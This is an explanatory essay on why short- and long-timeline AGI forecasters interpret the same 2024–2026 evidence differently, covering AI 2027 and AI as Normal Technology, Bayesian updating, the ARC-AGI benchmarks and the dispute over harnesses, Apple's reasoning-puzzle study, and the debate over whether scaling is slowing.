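# How Short- and Long-Timeline Camps Read the Same AI Results, 2024–2026

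## The two camps and how one result can support both

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. A forecaster's "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some other stated milestone, arrives. In conversation, people usually give only the median, the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have happened.

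Forecasters fall roughly into two camps. The short-timeline camp thinks AGI will most likely arrive within a few years. The long-timeline camp puts it a decade or more away, or expects its effects to take decades to spread through the economy. Between late 2024 and late 2026, both camps saw the same scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), mathematics competition results, trials with software developers, company revenues and job statistics. People on both sides often took the same result as support for their own view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a review that language models drafted and RAND Corporation researchers checked, notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

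### What a date refers to

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence", and some forecasting models use a stricter definition, an AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

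They also separate three events that people often treat as one: a system with the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; firms and people use it widely; and its effects show up in productivity, jobs or international politics. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different events.

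### Two positions from April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the short-timeline camp's best-known statement. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record in scored tournaments. *AI 2027* is a story with dated events about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds each model mainly to speed up the research behind the next one.

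A quantity called the AI R&D progress multiplier drives the story. A multiplier of 1.5 means that researchers with AI make as much progress on algorithms in one week as they would in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, a system that does the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By August the system does all the cognitive work of AI research as well as the best humans, and by December it is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

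Many readers missed the caveats in *AI 2027*. It warned that events within 2027 could run about five times slower or faster than in its story. Its forecast for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores in a straight line. From 2027 on, the feedback loop dominates, and the team called that period much less predictable. The team's single most likely year for AGI was 2027, but their medians were later because allowing for long delays pulls the median past the most likely year. At publication, the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen were 2028, 2031 and 2031, and all three had moved later by November 2025. Lifland recalled on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the team began to write.

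Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, describes how an advance passes through four steps: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and firms choose to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to fit. Each step depends on the one before it and on feedback from the ones after it. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn chess in hours because it played against itself, where mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars have taken some twenty years because every round of improvement needs data from real roads, where errors hurt people.

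Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that GPT-4's score on the American bar exam, reportedly in the top 10% of test takers, is weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam rewards recall of subject matter, which is what language models do best. More generally, they argue that the easier a skill is to test, the less it resembles professional work.

The short side's best reply challenges the four steps. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that AI companies are the most aggressive of all. No regulator stops a lab from using its newest model on its own research the day it is ready. If the feedback loop runs inside the lab, slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not hold it back. The long side's best answer is that a lab cannot produce the knowledge it lacks. Much of what makes workers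 useful is tacit or secret, or can be learned only by trying things on real people, and society rightly limits how fast anyone may do that. Neither argument depends on benchmark scores, which partly explains why the scores did so little to end the dispute.

### The camps are loose

Sarma and colleagues sort the experts into three types instead of two. Scaling maximalists expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm-shift advocates, among them the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, think language models lack something essential that nobody has invented yet. Economic sceptics may hold any view on when AGI will arrive, but they doubt it will change the economy quickly once it does.

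The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophic risk now expect AGI, or something they call AGI, very soon, but expect a very long wait for an AI that remakes the physical world. She thinks most of the old disagreement about timelines is now about how fast things will change after AGI. Views also divide along other lines. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their argument about jobs but rejects their argument about risk.

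What counts as a long timeline has also become shorter. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence among surveyed AI researchers moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's question sets a lower bar than many definitions. Second Thoughts remarks that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered a forecast of transformative AI "on the timescale of decades" quite fast. Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider themselves AI sceptics.

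### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen joined Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where the participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

The article is about "strong AGI", which it pictures as humans in the cloud. These systems would learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set. Its writers all expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI takes over one part of a job, people move to the remaining parts; when it automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck. They also agree that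 if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed in such a world.

The two sides are surprisingly close on benchmarks. Both think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems will match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and on the ARC-AGI puzzle series up to its third version. They also agree that AI may still struggle with ordinary tasks. Neither side would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on a standard website, because a system that does well on average can still make rare errors far worse than any travel agent would. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely".

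Much of what the two camps agree on is that certain outcomes are possible or would not be surprising, which rules out little. They disagree firmly about what the scores mean and what comes after them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they do not measure the skill people think they measure. A model could resolve every software issue in a test and still not replace a software engineer. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, and treats a few tests of AI research engineering and autonomous work as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. It expects developers to fix models' unreliability, probably within ten years and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take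 much longer.

The question of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, underlies these disagreements. In 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that this would start in two to ten years and expected it to overcome other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles are outside the AI, so a better design cannot remove them, and that strong AGI could only develop through long contact with the real world. They say that if recursive self-improvement happens, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

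If both camps expect AI systems to beat the benchmarks, beating them doesn't show which camp is right. The useful evidence comes later, from whether high scores lead to reliable work and whether AI research itself speeds up.

### Why observers see different things

The philosopher N. R. Hanson, in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn. Their eyes receive the same light, but Tycho, who believed that the sun circles a fixed earth, sees the sun climb, while Kepler sees the horizon dip away from a stationary sun. Hanson called this theory-laden observation, meaning that what people take themselves to see depends in part on what they already believe. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), extended the point to scientific communities. He argued that each works inside a paradigm, a shared stock of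 assumptions, model problems and standards, and that members of rival paradigms partly talk past each other.

Both sides describe their dispute as a difference in worldview. AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor write in a guide on their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that a worldview includes its own vocabulary and interpretations of evidence, so a claim can look clueless to someone with a different worldview. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of how people predict long-term technological change, attributes the dispute over AGI far more to beliefs about history and technology than to technical knowledge.

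Evidence can still settle such disagreements. Tycho and Kepler would have predicted the same time for dawn, so observing the dawn could not show who was right. Other observations could, including the tiny yearly shift in a star's position that Friedrich Bessel measured in 1838.

The physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why a single observation seldom settles a theory. Every prediction depends on both the theory and auxiliary assumptions, the extra premises that connect the theory to the instrument reading, so when a prediction fails, logic alone does not show which premise to drop. W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that a person can keep any belief by making large enough changes to their other beliefs. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that astronomers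 knew all the planets, and told observers where to look for another, and they found Neptune. He later explained a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, proposing a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the orbit in 1915. Le Verrier's inference was equally reasonable both times, and only later evidence showed that he was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan.

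An AI result also needs auxiliary assumptions before it bears on timelines. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Reading this as a sign of near-human software engineering requires assuming that the prompt did not contain most of the thinking, that people did not step in to fix problems during the run, and that the agents did not copy public code. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three co-authors, pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the run as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods.

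The two camps sometimes accept the same figure but interpret it differently. According to a survey that both discuss, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that most of them used it rarely, so it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and they doubt that it has spread faster than the personal computer did. AI Futures Project replies that hours are the wrong measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Narayanan and Kapoor's reading depends on the auxiliary assumption that time spent using a technology reflects its importance, which AI Futures Project does not share.

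### The same result in numbers

Probability theory gives a compact way to write this down. Take some result, and a hypothesis, "AGI by 2030". The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Express the reader's starting belief as odds (50% is 1 to 1, and 10% is 1 to 9). Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

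Reader A starts with a 50% probability that AGI will arrive by 2030, and gives the result a probability of 0.6 if it will and 0.3 if it will not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so A's odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and A's probability rises to 67%. Reader B starts at 10%, and gives the result a probability of 0.3 if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 0.4 if it will not. The ratio is 0.75, so B's odds go from 1:9 to 0.75:9 and B's probability falls to 7.7%.

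| | Before | Probability of result if AGI by 2030 | Probability of result if not | Likelihood ratio | After the result | After the opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% | 36% |
| Reader B | 10% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 7.7% | 11.5% |

A and B disagree about what the result would show, though neither has made an arithmetic error. Suppose a company reaches a record score by training its model heavily on tasks much like the test. A thinks such records would be rare if progress were slow. B thinks that if AGI were close, models would pick up new tasks without so much special practice, so a record reached this way is slight evidence that AGI is not close.

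A and B moved in opposite directions because they used different ratios, not because they started from different probabilities. Readers who share a ratio always move in the same direction. If B had used A's ratio, B would have risen to 18%, and if A had used B's, A would have fallen to 43%. Because their ratios differed, A's odds went from 9 times B's before the result to 24 times B's after it.

If B lowers the forecast when the result comes in, B must raise it when the result doesn't, here to 11.5%, as the last column of the table shows. This is because the two possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely B thought each outcome was, must average to the 10% B started with. Anyone who would have claimed support for the same view from either outcome has therefore made a mistake, whatever their assumptions, but detecting it requires knowing what they said beforehand.

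A reader may also hold that a result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should change nobody's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor took this position in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users and interest in their essay rose. They told their new readers that the release was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree, because their thesis is about how slowly effects follow capabilities. This position is consistent, but it means that a stall in capabilities wouldn't support their thesis, and that evidence for or against it has to come from workplaces and from AI research itself.

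For any result from 2024 to 2026, then, one has to ask what the test or statistic measured and under what conditions, what people in each camp said before and after it, and which auxiliary assumption separates their readings. One also has to ask what happened next, and whether later evidence supported that assumption, as it did for Neptune but not for Vulcan.

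## Reasoning models on abstraction puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows one to four pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns one grid into the other in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple task might pair grids of scattered shapes with grids that keep only the largest shape. Most people find the puzzles easy, and an early estimate put average human accuracy at about 85%.

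Chollet's paper, as quoted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how little experience a system needs to learn a new skill. By that definition, a high exam score is weak evidence of intelligence in a model that has read thousands of similar exams. ARC therefore requires only basic ideas about objects, shapes, symmetry and position, unlike GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam, which ask expert academic questions. Chollet made the tasks by hand and kept 100 of them private so that nobody could train on the answers. According to *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), he also meant the test to defeat programs that try every possible answer.

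Language models improved little on abstraction puzzles between 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0%, and 2024, when GPT-4o scored 5%. Simple programs that enumerated candidate rules had reached as much as 50%. Chollet pictured a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. In his view, it could retrieve these programs but could not write a new one for a new problem.

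In June 2024 François Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a competition to solve the ARC puzzles. On his podcast that month, Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet what would convince him that language models were on the path to AGI. Chollet said he would need to see a critical mass of cases in which a model handled tasks unlike anything in its training data. He also warned that somebody might beat ARC by training on millions of similar puzzles, which he would still call memorisation. In the same interview he said that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated that remark two years later.

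### o3's score in December 2024

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that a preview version scored 75.7% on 100 "semi-private" tasks with six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts per task, which took about 172 times the computing power, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize keeps semi-private tasks unpublished but has to send them to a company's servers to test its models.

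ARC Prize estimates the cost at $26 per task for the cheaper run and $4,560 for the expensive one. It has revised these figures twice because OpenAI never sold the preview and the estimates are based on other models' prices. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

The short-timeline camp saw abstraction puzzles as a barrier that a leading sceptic had chosen himself and that had given way almost at once. Bennett and Perrier reported in *An AI system has reached human level on a test* that many AI researchers and developers felt "something just changed".

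Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that it could adapt to tasks it had never met. He thought it searched through many possible chains of reasoning until it found one that solved the task, and so wrote new programs. But he concluded that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these scores, so further progress would depend on new ideas. He did not think o3 was AGI. Even the expensive run failed about 9% of the public tasks, some of them very easy for people.

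Chollet could therefore treat the result as evidence against his earlier doubts about language models but in support of his doubts about scaling. Which matters more depends on whether o3 was a new kind of system or the old kind with more training. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought the talk of search was misguided and that o3 might be a single language model generating text as usual. OpenAI had disclosed too little for outsiders to tell.

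In 2025 Chollet told Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, because models could now adapt to a new problem while working on it, which he had considered the main missing ability. He has not changed his view of scaling, and in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* he argues that making models bigger no longer brings progress toward intelligence.

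The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought OpenAI had given a false impression. OpenAI had trained the preview on 300 of ARC's 400 public training tasks, but its video did not make that clear. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus complained that a person would take the test without such preparation. He wanted to see the same model's score without the special training, and Chollet agreed that this would have been the best comparison. Marcus also objected that the published graphs made the jump from o1 to o3 look bigger than it was by leaving out research systems, such as one from an MIT laboratory that had scored about halfway between the two.

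Marcus accepted that training on the 300 tasks was allowed. That was far fewer than the millions of similar puzzles Chollet had worried about, and the hidden tasks used different rules, so memorised answers can't account for the score. But without a comparison to the same model without that training, nobody could say how much it had helped.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, liked ARC because it seemed to require solving puzzles with little training, few examples and little computation. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) she called o3's performance "quite amazing" but noted that it used a great deal of computation. She withdrew her earlier description of this as brute force, because a trained model that proposes likely solutions searches more cleverly than that. Her main worry was whether o3 had found the rules Chollet intended. She recalled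 a neural network that learned to play the video game Breakout very well but did dramatically worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels.

Mitchell's group later tested this in *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*. Beger, Fu and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of easy tasks that each test one concept, such as top versus bottom, and asked o3 for both the answer and the rule. In one case it produced the correct grid but gave a rule that had nothing to do with top and bottom and did not fit two of the examples. In a fuller paper in October 2025, the group reported that the best models, given the grids as text, matched people on answers but stated the intended rule much less often. This is good evidence that a model can solve an ARC task without finding the right abstraction. It is less clear how often that happens, since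 the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that it scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, called this very telling. He was right that customers could not get the performance OpenAI had shown in December. But OpenAI had confirmed that the released model was a different version, so the lower scores do not show that the December result was false.

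The objection about cost did not last. Chollet had predicted that costs would fall quickly, and by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on the original test. Alberto calls its cost per task negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, published in the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

In March 2025, ARC Prize, which had renamed the test ARC-AGI, released a second version, ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the grids but has harder rules. Chollet had guessed the previous December that o3 might score under 30% on it. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the released o3 scored about 3%, against 60% for an average person. On their highest settings, o3 and the smaller o4-mini timed out or gave no response on most tasks. Less than a week before ARC Prize published these scores, the economist Tyler Cowen declared o3 to be AGI.

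The best entry in that year's contest, which limits computing power, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) attributes most of the year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a program proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, uses the errors to improve it and repeats. Some competitive entries were networks of only 7 million parameters with no prior training. These networks can only solve this kind of puzzle, so a good ARC score alone does not show general ability. By July 2026, GPT-5.6, a general-purpose model, also scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

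ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid format with games. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 25 March 2026) describes hundreds of turn-based environments with no instructions and no stated goal. Players have to work out by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions a player takes, so trying everything scores poorly. Ordinary people can solve all the games. The best model at launch scored 0.37%, which ARC Prize revised to 0.5% in April.

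A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two leading models playing. The models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. A common failure was to notice correctly what a single action did but misunderstand the game as a whole. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which took the test in September, was by contrast good at understanding whole games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra took notes in a shorthand it had invented, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction the player faced.

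Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the test. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that gives the model the task, manages its memory and passes on its actions.

### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can keep notes between moves, but when GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, took the test in July, the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action. Sol scored 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2%.

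OpenAI objected on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), calling the low score puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. It reran Sol with two settings from its own API enabled. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of cutting it off as the official harness did. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3%.

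The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings that any customer can use, so long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. In effect, he conceded that the official test had put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the official harness and one that uses such general settings, which it calls the Provider Adapter.

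| Model (2026) | Standard harness | With the provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.37% (later 0.5%) | |
| GPT-5.5, spring | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had itself published the comparison. It also notes that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

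The long-timeline camp can argue that the software around the model accounts for much of the score. ARC Prize partly agrees, since it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The short-timeline camp can answer that a human player also remembers the reasoning behind the last move, and that nobody designed these settings for the games. Both points are fair and matter for judging how good Astra is, but they matter less for judging how fast models are improving. Between Sol and Astra, the score rose by 55 points in the Standard harness and by about 62 with OpenAI's settings, and either gain is very large for two months.

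ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

### Whether the goalposts moved

Some in the short-timeline camp accuse Chollet of replacing the test whenever AI passes it. They can cite his 2019 paper, where he wrote that ARC can measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", and the prize's June 2024 launch announcement, which placed a solution on the critical path to AGI. As Mitchell remarked, the new name, ARC-AGI, also encouraged people to equate the two. After o3 reached the average human score, Chollet wrote that it was not AGI and that a harder test was on its way.

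The dates mostly support Chollet. His December 2024 post says that ARC-AGI-2 had been in the works since 2022, long before o3, and that work had already begun on a third version in a completely different format. ARC Prize's list of announcements dates a preview of ARC-AGI-3 to the summer of 2025, when models still did badly on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet had also said repeatedly during 2024 that passing ARC would not prove AGI. In the December post, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, and he has not changed that criterion.

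His forecast for the third version also fits what he said afterwards. At the launch, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported his view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. When the improvement came, ARC Prize called it a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but declined to call Astra AGI. It noted that the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

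The charge applies more strongly to people who used a launch score to show how far away AGI was. According to The Decoder, the test's creators said in March 2026 that scores below 1% showed how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. But the designers of each new version look for tasks that current models fail, so a score near zero on release day is almost guaranteed, whether AGI is three years away or thirty. In terms of the earlier calculation, such a score has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

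How long each test lasted is more informative. Models took five years to reach the average human score on ARC-AGI-1. They passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months after its release, and reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in the more generous harness, after a little over five months. The short-timeline camp can fairly read this as acceleration, but AI companies were also trying harder, which shortens the time a test lasts. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all began to publish ARC-AGI scores with their models, and that November ARC Prize announced that five frontier labs were sponsoring the third version.

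The two camps also want different things from the test. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns any skill a person can learn, while OpenAI defines it by economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work, so the launch scores don't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition.

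### Apple's puzzle experiment

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of a different kind, chosen because they could be made harder step by step without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The others were a checkers puzzle, a block-stacking puzzle and a river crossing, in which pairs of people share a small boat under a rule about who may be left with whom. A simulator checked every move.

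The team compared reasoning models from Anthropic and DeepSeek with versions of the same models that answered without long reasoning. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty ones. Past a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving a model the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five in the river crossing, even though the river crossing has a much shorter solution. The team suspected that the model had seen few large river crossings in training.

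In a post titled *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus immediately cited the paper as confirmation of his long-standing claim that neural networks fail outside the range of their training data. He conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs.

Critics attacked the experiment itself. The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen wrote with help from Anthropic's Claude. He made three main points. First, the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles have solutions too long for the models' output limits, and some models' outputs stated that they were stopping to save space. Second, the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Third, when he asked for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, the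 models wrote it correctly. Lawsen later said that he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained mathematical mistakes, but the river-crossing objection was sound.

The objection about output limits explains less than Lawsen's readers thought. If a model needs ten tokens (word fragments) to write down each move, ten discs take about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Apple allowed. The list of moves exceeds that limit only at thirteen discs, but most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed by ten. A model might still stop early because the list is long and repetitive, but that is different from running out of tokens.

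Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles the next month, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and their results partly support both sides. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, the models easily solved versions with more than 100 pairs, so the most striking failure Apple reported came from a flaw in the test. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight discs, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so the output limit did not fully explain their difficulty there.

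The two readings differ on whether carrying out a long procedure by hand, without a mistake, tests reasoning. If it does, the models had a serious weakness, but if it mostly tests care, the weakness may lie in how people run the models, and a better arrangement could remove it. Meyerson and colleagues tried one such arrangement in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). They split a twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi into single moves and had several fresh copies of a small language model vote on each one. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, though the researchers had supplied the strategy and the copies only had to follow it.

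## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the question of a scaling slowdown

Others besides Chollet doubted that bigger models would keep getting smarter. In November 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o3, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it that spring, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the reports by posting "there is no wall". In December, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

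Sutskever expected AI to keep improving as researchers found something else to scale. A year later, he told Dwarkesh Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

### What scaling buys

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how developers score these predictions. If the text reads "I really like chocolate", they show the model "I really like" and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The average of these values over a whole text is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss would be 1.39.

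In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist then working with OpenAI, and his colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) goes up, provided the model and its data grow too. With *L* for loss and *C* for compute, their fit was roughly

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Starting from 1.00, three tenfold increases bring it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by a little less. Diminishing returns were part of the law from the start, so a company can get exactly the improvement the law predicts and still find it disappointing for the money. The law also doesn't predict how useful a drop in loss will be in practice.

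Developers have two other ways to improve a model. After pre-training, they can use reinforcement learning to turn it into a reasoning model, and when it is in use they can let it think for longer. In Raschka's summary, pre-training gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. The loss figure misses much of the gain from post-training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses that OpenAI acknowledges, since a model that reasons step by step becomes more capable without its loss going down.

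### Two launches

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, describing it as the company's largest and best model for chat. Altman called it giant and expensive and warned that it would not crush benchmarks because it was not a reasoning model. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own tests. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%. But o3-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model, scored 87.3%. Ordinary users found the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o hard to see. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, posted five pairs of answers for a public vote, and most voters preferred GPT-4o's answer in four of them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025.

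GPT-5 followed on 7 August. Altman said that talking to GPT-4 had been like talking to a college student and that GPT-5 was like a PhD-level expert in any field. GPT-5 combined a fast model with a reasoning model, and software called a router chose between them. OpenAI reported 94.6% on the 2025 AIME and far fewer factual errors than o3. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that GPT-5 could handle longer tasks than any model it had tested before. But the launch went badly. The router broke on the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem much dumber than it was, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users complained about losing it.

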